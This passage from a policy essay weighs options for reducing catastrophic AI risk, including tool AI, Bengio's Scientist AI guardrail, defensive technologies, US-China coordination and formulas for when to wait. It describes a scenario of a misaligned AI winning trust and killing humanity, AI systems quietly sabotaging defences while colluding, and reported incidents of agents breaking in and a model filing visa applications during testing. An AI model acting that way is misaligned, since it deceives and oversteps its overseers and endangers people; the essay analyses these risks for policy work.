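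There is some evidence that AI can help people agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had an AI system read the opinions of people in small groups and write a statement the group could support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The participants were members of the British public discussing social and political questions, and they had little to lose by agreeing. Rival governments negotiating over AI would have more at stake, and they would have to trust whoever built the mediator.

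### Tool AI

Another approach is to build a less dangerous kind of AI instead. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining generality, autonomy and high capability, and he recommends "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes can be far better than any human at that task without being general, and a chatbot can answer questions on almost any subject without carrying out long plans of its own.

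Many narrow AI tools already exist, and Aguirre (2024) points out in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that some play games such as Go better than any human. He thinks people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without building general systems that outperform them. To keep developers from building such systems, he proposes hard national and international limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. So one company can build tool AI on its own, but most of the safety in Aguirre's plan comes from everyone else agreeing not to build anything stronger.

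In February 2024, he drew the line at systems significantly more capable than those then available. Developers have since crossed it, so a government that adopted his proposal now would have to choose a new line or give up systems already in use.

Developers can also easily turn a tool into an agent. Aguirre noted in 2024 that they could make a language model pursue goals by adding a "wrapper", a program that calls the model repeatedly. He put a 90% chance on AI reaching a high human level of agency by combining existing methods with other known techniques. Developers also have a commercial reason to build agents, because customers will pay more for an assistant that finishes a job than for one that only explains how to do it. Even defenders use agents. The software that Anthropic shares with security teams lets Claude map a program, send out further AI agents to search it and write up what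 they find.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, wants to build AI without any goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. Its two main parts would be a world model, which proposes theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability.

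Researchers could use the Scientist AI to suggest experiments, including experiments on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking any action above a set threshold. The threshold would have to be very strict because risk accumulates over many actions. If an agent took a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

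The paper sets out a design and a research plan. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build the system. Nobody has shown that training can make a very capable system predict accurately without also giving it hidden goals, and much depends on this. If the system worked, it would be one of the few options here that directly address loss of control. But its owner could still build a program that uses it to find the action that would best achieve some aim and then takes that action.

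### Moonshot's filtered model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried a more modest way to make a model safer. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

Moonshot acted without a treaty or a promise from any competitor, and it accepted a worse result on a test where companies normally want to do well. The filter doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, because the filter cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the skill presumably comes from being good at programming and reasoning, which no developer wants to remove.

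Filtering is particularly useful for a model like this one because Moonshot published its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, on 4 November. Users who can run a model on their own computers can often train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but adding knowledge that filtering kept out is harder. A determined group could still train the model on hacking material.

The release also shows how short a defender's head start can be. Anthropic began Glasswing in April 2026. Seven months later, anyone with enough computing power could download a strong hacking model, and maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

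### When defence costs more than attack

An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 2% chance of finding each of them. The chance of finding at least one is 87%. Repairing half the flaws lowers it only to 64%, and repairing 90 of them lowers it to 18%. Early repairs therefore reduce the risk less than late ones, and a defence that stops halfway may hardly be worth the effort.

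Attack and defence also use the same skills. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and wrote an attack that would have let someone run a convincing fake of a bank's website. In this case, the maintainers fixed the flaw. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but warns of a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly but are slow to fix them.

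The imbalance could be worse in biology, since one person may release a pathogen while defenders have to protect every crowded building. Many necessary defences are also public goods, which benefit people who never paid for them. Buterin recognises that open defensive projects often lack a workable business model and need other funding.

These are reasons to start early. The outlook for software is still hopeful, because once a repair is finished, companies can distribute it to every user at almost no cost, though changes to buildings take longer.

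### Defence against a superintelligence

The sharpest dispute is about whether defences would work against a misaligned AI far more capable than people. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, such a system wins the trust of its makers and the US government and then kills most of humanity with a biological weapon. Buterin replied in July 2025 that better defences could make this much harder, and that he preferred protecting potential victims to trying to eliminate every threat.

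Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that defences are better where they are practical. But societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can protect everyone from every attack. He thinks superintelligence is similar, so the most powerful AI systems have to be trustworthy. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, adds in the same discussion that AI would build the defences in this scenario. If the best systems were misaligned and working together, they could quietly fail to produce the defence that would stop them.

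Tom Davidson, another participant, suggests a way to detect sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo expects some employees to conclude that the AI was hostile, but too few to build a consensus, because sabotage would be hard to tell apart from a reasonable difference in priorities. He concedes that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and made defence a priority.

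Davidson's test seems worth running, but it works best while human experts can still recognise a good defence. It becomes less useful as AI surpasses those experts, which is also when the company would need it most.

Defences may help more if several developers have systems of similar ability and at least one of those systems is trustworthy. Kokotajlo fears even a six-month lead would be too much for defenders to overcome. Davidson thinks six months might not be decisive, since an AI would need years to build the factories and other infrastructure for a takeover. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that there would be more opportunity to develop and deploy defences if superintelligence took longer to arrive.

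### Whether any of this meets the risk limit

The AI Futures Project estimates a 75% chance of AI takeover under full-speed development and a 40% chance under a safety-case regime. These estimates do not include people misusing AI, so even perfect protection against misuse would leave both roughly unchanged.

Defences that also obstruct an AI takeover could lower its probability. But to bring a 40% probability down to the illustrative limit of 1%, they would have to stop 39 of every 40 takeovers that would otherwise succeed. A capable AI would choose where to attack. If defences stopped 99% of cyberattacks, 99% of engineered plagues and half of all attempts at mass persuasion, an AI that chose persuasion would still succeed half the time.

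Tool AI and Scientist AI might meet the limit if every developer built only these kinds of AI. A single developer that switches to them removes only its own contribution to the danger, much like one that drops out of the race. No option in this group seems likely to meet a strict limit for loss of control by itself. For a narrower danger, such as an engineered pandemic, a combination of screening, clean air and fast vaccines might meet a strict limit.

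Defensive technologies help against the larger danger mostly by improving other options. In the earlier formula for a slowdown, the risk was 10% if the agreement held and 80% if it collapsed. With a 60% chance of the agreement holding, the total risk is 38%. If better defences lowered the risk after a collapse to 60%, the total would fall to 30%, even if they did nothing while the agreement lasted. A developer could lose this gain by treating the new defences as permission to move faster.

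## The objection that coordination is unavailable

Defensive technologies and one company's own precautions can lower the risk from AI, but the options that might bring it under a strict limit mostly require rivals to act together. A critic can accept that a slowdown would work and still object that it will not happen. The objection has four steps:

1. The new options that might meet the risk limit need several companies or governments to act together.
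2. They will not act together before it is too late.
3. An option that depends on something other people will not do is not a real option for whoever has to choose.
4. Planning around such options therefore distracts from the choice at hand, which is among the options already on the list.

The critic is mostly right that these options need joint action. A halt, Plan A or a world that builds only tool AI would each need at least the United States and China. But as theories of feasibility show, a company that can't choose a joint slowdown can still propose one. So the objection's strength depends mainly on how unlikely an agreement is, and on what people would do with their time if they stopped pursuing one.

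Even if an agreement is possible, the critic can be right that pursuing it is a distraction, provided the same effort would reduce risk more elsewhere. Lifland's estimates imply a 55% risk of AI takeover with domestic regulation and 28% under Plan A, a difference of 27 percentage points. If a team of diplomats could raise the chance of Plan A by one percentage point, they would lower the overall risk by 0.27 points. If the same team had a one-in-ten chance of improving domestic regulation enough to cut its risk from 55% to 50%, the expected reduction would be 0.5 points, and they should work on regulation. But if they could raise the chance of Plan A by two points, the two projects would be about equally good, so a low chance of success doesn't by itself make work on an agreement a distraction.

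### Commercial pressure

The companies that would have to slow down have made large financial commitments. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. The companies will owe much of this money whether or not anyone releases a stronger model.

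Some of these commitments don't depend on a race. A data centre can earn money by running existing models, which most of the proposed slowdowns would allow. Share prices are a bigger problem, because investors are paying for growth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and also warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

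A president who ordered a slowdown would have to worry about the economy as well as about China. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output next year. AI stocks fell after the heads of the leading companies called in September for a slowdown.

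AI companies do not always give in to financial pressure. Altman said OpenAI would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay shows only that it would accept a modest cost.

### Distrust between the United States and China

Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published its view of the coming summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), which adds, "Don't count them out either." Experts who spoke to Fortune also thought a deal unlikely. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) described both leaders as seemingly uninterested in the idea and perhaps even hostile to it.

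China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Carnegie Endowment). Chinese state media went further, quoting Chinese experts who believe that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium.

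A slowdown on equal terms could not be both an American trick and a gift to China, but each suspicion makes more sense when applied to a particular proposal. Amodei wants export controls to hold China back while democracies regulate their own companies, so Chinese officials have some reason to see his plan as containment. Plan A would let China catch up, which is what worries American critics.

At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting serious incidents, but they did not agree to a slowdown. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), they did not say which incidents would qualify or what each would have to tell the other. The talks had not yet taken place by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds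 Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The alert channel between the U.S. and China suggests that the two governments can cooperate against accidents that would hurt both of them, even while they compete, though it doesn't commit either one to slowing down. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Inspectors would need reliable tests to enforce any limit on what AI systems can do.

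### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei has proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and giving the government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences the rules meant to restrain it so that they benefit it instead, for example by keeping out new competitors.

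The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused the same companies of trying to protect their market dominance. But a proposal can benefit its author and still make AI safer, and a rule that covers only the largest developers does little to keep start-ups out.

Sacks had proposed an alternative in September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. Liability needs no treaty, and strict European product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. But it works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and nobody would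 be left to sue after an extinction. If an accident caused $20 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $2 trillion, the company would bear at most a tenth of the cost.

Even if Sacks is wrong about the plan, his opposition is evidence for the objection. Leicht thinks the US government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation between companies, bind companies that refused to join, and eventually extend the rules abroad. He adds that Trump has shown no interest and that Congress seems unlikely to act in time.

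### Developers who do not believe in the danger

An agreement also needs cooperation from people who think its purpose is mistaken. Leicht points out that part of the frontier AI industry has not joined the calls to slow down, and that the world could face almost as much risk if even one major developer kept going.

The doubters include eminent scientists such as Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years and later founded his own AI company. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Sacks took a similar view of the September warnings, saying in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

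A developer with these views might still accept a joint slowdown for fear of losing a race, but would be more tempted to cheat. The critic can add that even a few doubters can undermine a slowdown, because if six companies slow down, a seventh could take their customers and hire their frustrated researchers.

### What rival companies agreed in September

Evidence against the objection also grew in 2026. In a September essay, Amodei argued that leading companies must improve their models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, replied that "Dario is right."

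The companies made few firm commitments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman called Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. Each promise binds only the company that made it, and that company can withdraw it.

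The companies did not agree on what a slower pace means. Leicht lists several possible definitions, including limits on what models can do, on the use of computing power, and on the share of a company's resources that may go into developing new systems. By mid-September, Leicht had seen little serious response to Amodei's ideas from the rest of the industry.

The conduct of the companies calling for restraint also gives grounds for doubt. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that they were still speeding up their work on computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares. The newspaper has a political interest in this conclusion, but further evidence for it came on 29 September, when OpenAI presented a range of products designed to make AI more independent.

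The September statements are still evidence against the view that coordination is hopeless because every company wants to race. Martin, like Axios, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. If so, verification and enforcement might change what they do. But a company can also call for a joint slowdown because it expects never to have to carry one out.

### Outside auditors by the end of the year

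Also on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding".

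The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) reported the agreement three days later in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

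All of this is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors' work once they are hired. The six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese company. The commitments concern safety checks, so a company could meet every deadline while developing AI as fast as it can. Basu summarises the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

The accord is some evidence that rivals can coordinate, because six of them accepted the same tasks and dates. It might also help enforce a later slowdown, since auditors who already know a company's systems could check whether the company was obeying a limit on pace. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. If the administration shares Sacks's view, the accord may reduce the pressure for anything stronger.

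### Public opinion on the pace of AI

Politicians who wanted a slowdown would probably have public support in the United States. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In a survey the same year for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it is proven safe and controllable.

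These results undermine the claim that voters would never accept a slowdown. But survey respondents don't have to give anything up, and voters who prefer slower development may care more about prices or healthcare when they choose a candidate. They might also change their minds if a slowdown reduced the value of their pensions. Neither survey covers people in China, whose government would have to agree to any joint slowdown. Both surveys predate the incidents and warnings of 2026, which may have changed public opinion.

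### Three precedents

Governments have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, with very different results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited gases that destroy the ozone layer, and countries later strengthened it until it covered nearly all production. The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate their first limits on nuclear missiles, which they signed in 1972. But UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, went on for 13 years before governments agreed to begin drafting rules. The Science Diplomat reported that agreement in November 2026. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

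| | Montreal Protocol | US-Soviet missile limits | UN talks on autonomous weapons | A US-China AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parties needed at first** | 24 countries and the European Community | 2 | More than 120, by consensus | 2 |
| **Ease of checking** | Good: production records and air samples | Good: satellites can count missile silos | Poor: a software update can make a weapon autonomous | Mixed: large data centres are visible, research is not |
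| **Substitutes** | Other chemicals | Other weapons, more warheads per missile | Remotely piloted weapons | Existing AI and narrow tools |
| **Cost of compliance** | Fairly low | Low: each side kept its deterrent | High for armies that rely on autonomy | High for companies and for a country that expects to win |

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging case, but an AI slowdown lacks some of its advantages. A few chemical companies made most of the ozone-depleting gases, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits before the signing because it expected to sell replacements. Existing AI is a poor substitute for the much better AI that an AI company's investors expect.

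The protocol also began modestly. Countries first agreed to halve their use of the main gases by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely. They restricted trade with countries that didn't join and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. An AI agreement could likewise start with audits and add limits on development later. Controls on chip exports might serve the same purpose as the trade restrictions, though they work only while members control the chip supply.

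Cheating on the protocol did far less harm than cheating on an AI slowdown might. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone layer recovers over decades, so a six-year violation was serious but repairable. By contrast, the response window in Gan's model of an AI pause was at most 12 months.

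The missile agreements are a closer match in how many parties were involved and how much they distrusted each other. Amodei uses them to argue for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. According to ABC News, he thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, much as a cap on missiles left each country able to deter an attack.

The comparison with missile treaties is useful but incomplete. A hidden year of AI progress might be decisive, whereas a hundred hidden missiles would not have won a war once each side had enough to destroy the other. The 1972 agreement capped launchers but not warheads, and both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. An AI agreement that capped computing power would similarly encourage companies to look for more efficient methods. The superpowers also relied mostly on satellites to check compliance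 at first, and accepted regular inspections of missile sites only in a 1987 treaty. AI inspectors would need much closer access from the start.

The UN talks support the objection most strongly. If an AI treaty took as long, governments that began talking now would start drafting it in 2039. But the talks require consensus, so one government among more than 120 can block progress. The United States and Russia both resisted binding rules. Two governments negotiating over large data centres would have an easier task if both wanted an agreement. The table cannot show whether they would. The reluctance of major powers is the clearest similarity between an AI slowdown and the UN talks.

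### Some options need few parties

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that they don't need the whole world to agree at first. Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI, and most of them are in the United States or China. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with those two governments.

Governments could also start with an easier agreement. Of the international agreements Amodei describes, the most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on his speed limit on self-improving AI.

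The critic can answer that each party has more power when there are fewer of them. Either the United States or China can prevent a deal between them by refusing, and they have more reason to distrust each other than almost any other pair of countries. Other countries would also catch up eventually, so a small agreement would have to grow. Amodei's most feasible agreement also does the least about AI that escapes human control. A ban on AI-designed weapons could be well worth having, but it could leave the risk of AI takeover almost unchanged.

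This answer is strong against anyone who treats a narrow agreement as a solution, but weaker against someone who wants one as a first step, because inspectors and negotiators could gain experience on a subject where failure would do less harm. Someone who argues this still has to explain why a broader agreement would follow.

### Governments can compel companies

Companies do not need to reach an agreement if a government gives them orders, and a national law could bind even a developer that doubts the danger. The US government has already used export controls to restrict access to some models.

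It has been less willing to control their development. In June 2026 Trump created a process that lets security agencies examine some models for up to 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary and the agencies cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration's task force took a firmer tone when it began work in October, telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

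Someone who doubts that companies will cooperate can also doubt that governments will. A law needs a legislature willing to pass it, and Johnson has said that AI companies can regulate themselves. The September accord mentions possible "laws or regulations" but does not commit the administration to any. A US law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, which is the main reason American politicians give for not passing one.

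Compulsion therefore reduces the problem without removing it. Supporters have to persuade one government in each country instead of persuading half a dozen companies to trust one another, and the governments then have to trust each other. That is probably an improvement, because governments can inspect and punish companies, and most companies would rather obey a law than lose their business. But it leaves the decision to a few politicians, who may share Sacks's view of the danger.

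### Political will can change after an incident

The politics of AI changed quickly in 2026, partly because AI systems had started to cause trouble. Martin attributes the September calls for restraint to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, evidence that people had tried to use AI for biological weapons research, and accumulating warnings from scientists. The next month, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this incident led to the task force's first action.

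Singer thinks China's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects its rivalry with the United States more than a permanent view, and that China too may change its position if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The Cold War offers a precedent. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The two countries agreed to set up a direct communications link in June 1963, and in August they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those held underground.

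However, an incident has to be frightening enough to change policy without being the catastrophe itself. The first AI system capable of taking over might avoid causing alarm beforehand. Politicians can also respond badly. The administration's main response to the summer's failures was an accord that left companies to police themselves. After a more serious incident, a government might seize control of its AI industry and race harder, especially if it blamed a foreign rival.

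Preparation would improve the chance of a useful response to a crisis. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so they had years of work behind them when the Cuban missile crisis made an agreement more attractive. Governments would need similar preparation for an agreement on AI. Suppose a serious incident makes both the United States and China willing to slow down, but the alarm fades after six months. Inspections and equipment might take a year to prepare, so the two governments would need to have done most of that work before the incident to sign while both are willing.

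The critic can still say that the incident may never come. That is a fair reason to prefer preparations that would be useful anyway, such as tests of AI systems, and to be careful about expensive ones that would be useless without a treaty.

### Assuming failure can help to cause it

Carlsmith warned that pessimism about a rival can also be self-fulfilling. If American officials are certain that China will race, they speed up, and Chinese officials do the same in response.

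Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that something like this has already happened. American fears grew after 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. The article argues that the story of a race may rest on misunderstandings of China's goals, and has damaged international cooperation and crowded out useful policy. Martin describes a related fatalism among the leaders of AI companies, who tend to assume that any technology that can be invented eventually will be.

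The effect is easiest to see in the stag hunt, where each side would slow down if it trusted the other. In one of the earlier examples, a country should wait only if it was at least 63% sure that its rival would wait too. If its officials start out 70% sure and constant talk of an unavoidable race lowers this to 55%, the talk has prevented an agreement that both sides wanted. If they start at 10%, the same talk makes no difference, and neither would a campaign of optimism that raised their confidence to 25%.

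The critic can reply that some pessimism is accurate. If one side would rather win than share power, the other side's hope won't change that, and a country that slowed down out of hope would be in danger. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme. Other governments would have been wise to be more suspicious.

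The two sides of this argument disagree about how China and the United States would respond to an offer that each could verify. Public statements reveal little about this, because a government that wanted a deal might hide its interest to get better terms. A response to a modest proposal, such as letting each country's inspectors visit one of the other's data centres, would reveal more. The country making the proposal would risk little if the other refused, and a refusal would be better evidence for the objection than anything the two governments said in September.

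## How long to search, and what to do if nothing is found

A government can always keep waiting for a better option, because nobody can prove that none will turn up. The advice to create new options is therefore useful only if it comes with a rule for when to stop waiting and take the best option available.

### A test for waiting

Suppose a government can take the least-bad option today, with a risk of catastrophe r. It could instead wait a year, with a chance p that a new option with a lower risk s arrives in that time. Waiting adds a risk d, for instance because rivals keep racing. If nothing arrives, the government takes the least-bad option a year late. The total risk of waiting is approximately

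d + ps + (1 − p)r,

which is lower than r when

p(r − s) > d.

With r = 12% and s = 2%, the new option would remove 10 percentage points of risk. If waiting adds 1 point of risk, p must be above 10% for waiting to be safer than proceeding. If waiting adds 4 points, p must be above 40%.

Those numbers are invented, and published estimates are less encouraging. According to Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% under Plan A and 40% under the safety-case regime. On these estimates, holding out for Plan A makes sense only if the whole wait adds less than 1.25 percentage points of risk at the low end of that chance, or 5 points at the high end. In the AI Futures Project's example, full-speed development carries a 75% risk over 18 months. If that risk were spread evenly, a government that let its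 companies race while it waited would reach even the 5-point limit in about five weeks.

The test doesn't include the risk limit. An option with a 2% risk may be well worth waiting for and still exceed a limit of 1%.

### Longer waits and reversible steps

One year may be the wrong period to consider. Suppose engineers cannot finish an inspection device this year but have a 50% chance of finishing it next year. Waiting fails the one-year test because p is zero. Over two years, at 1 point of risk a year, waiting would add 2 points and remove an expected 5, so it would be worthwhile.

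An agreement may also become more likely. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that people who doubt a deal between the United States and China assume the danger will stay abstract. If progress is gradual, the danger will be visible in existing systems. But by then, waiting will probably be more dangerous too.

Safety research can make waiting worthwhile even if no new option arrives. If a year of research lowers the risk of the least-bad option by g points, the condition becomes

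p(r − s) + (1 − p)g > d.

In the example where waiting adds 4 points, research that removes 2 points lowers the required p from 40% to 25%.

A government can often proceed with development while it keeps searching. Suppose that 2 points of the 12% risk fall in the first year and 10 points later, and that a new option with a 2% risk has a 20% chance of arriving. If waiting adds 1 point of risk, the total risk of waiting is 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 11%. Proceeding now and switching if the new option arrives gives 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.4%. Both are safer than proceeding without searching, which carries the full 12%. But if a year of development would rule out switching to the new option, proceeding carries the full 12% even with a search, and waiting is safer.

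### What a year of delay costs

Even if every developer stopped, people would keep dying of causes that advanced AI might cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines this harm from the point of view of people alive today. Kokotajlo compared even Plan A to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery on a patient with an otherwise fatal disease.

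He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%. This calculation compares only launching immediately with never launching.

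Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let q be the risk today, k the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is

t = (1/k) × ln[q(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, it gives these delays:

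| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk today 12% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 1.8 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

When research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, unless catastrophe is almost certain. When research is very fast, a short wait is enough.

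Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is much too high. He uses 0.75%, the share of the world's population that dies each year. Bostrom gets his figure by spreading deaths evenly over 40 years, but most people alive today will die later than that implies. With a 12% risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching immediately is best at Bostrom's rate, while waiting 6.6 years is best at Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's rate would be too low for a delay of several decades, since today's population would grow old in that time.

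For future generations, whom Carlsmith would also count, the main harm from delay is the risk of another existential catastrophe, which he estimates at 0.1% per year. In the search test with 10 points to gain, p must exceed 25% with Bostrom's death rate, 7.5% with Carlsmith's, and only 1% with his figure for other catastrophes. All three thresholds assume that dangerous AI development stops during the wait. If it continues, the risk from it will probably be much larger than any of these harms.

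Giving weight to future generations doesn't justify waiting for near-certain safety, though. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose other catastrophes add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, and research removes a twentieth of the remaining AI risk each year. Once the AI risk has fallen to about 2%, another year of research removes only 0.1 percentage points, which just offsets the risk from other catastrophes, so further delay is no longer worthwhile.

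The harm done by waiting can also change. Carlsmith worries that AI will make biological attacks easier, which would make a long delay more dangerous. Better medicine would make delay less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if people could expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay at today's death rates. People who are old or seriously ill also lose more by waiting, so they have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and healthy.

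In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who is apparently Bostrom says he would not argue that considering only people alive today is correct, or that it is his overall view. Bostrom suggests that developers be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching advanced AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to progress fastest when researchers can study the actual system. This is a good reason to save some of the waiting for later, but only if developers can pause at that stage despite the race.

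### When only part of a plan succeeds

In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an ideal outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, the best achievable outcome generally departs from some of the others too. Meeting as many of the conditions as possible can therefore make things worse. Suppose a monopoly pollutes a river. It produces less than competing firms would in order to keep its price high, which also limits the pollution. If a government breaks up the monopoly but cannot control pollution, the new competitors may do more damage to the river.

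Plan A could go wrong in a similar way. It holds back AI software while companies keep adding chips, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the agreement collapsed, the added chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement might take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

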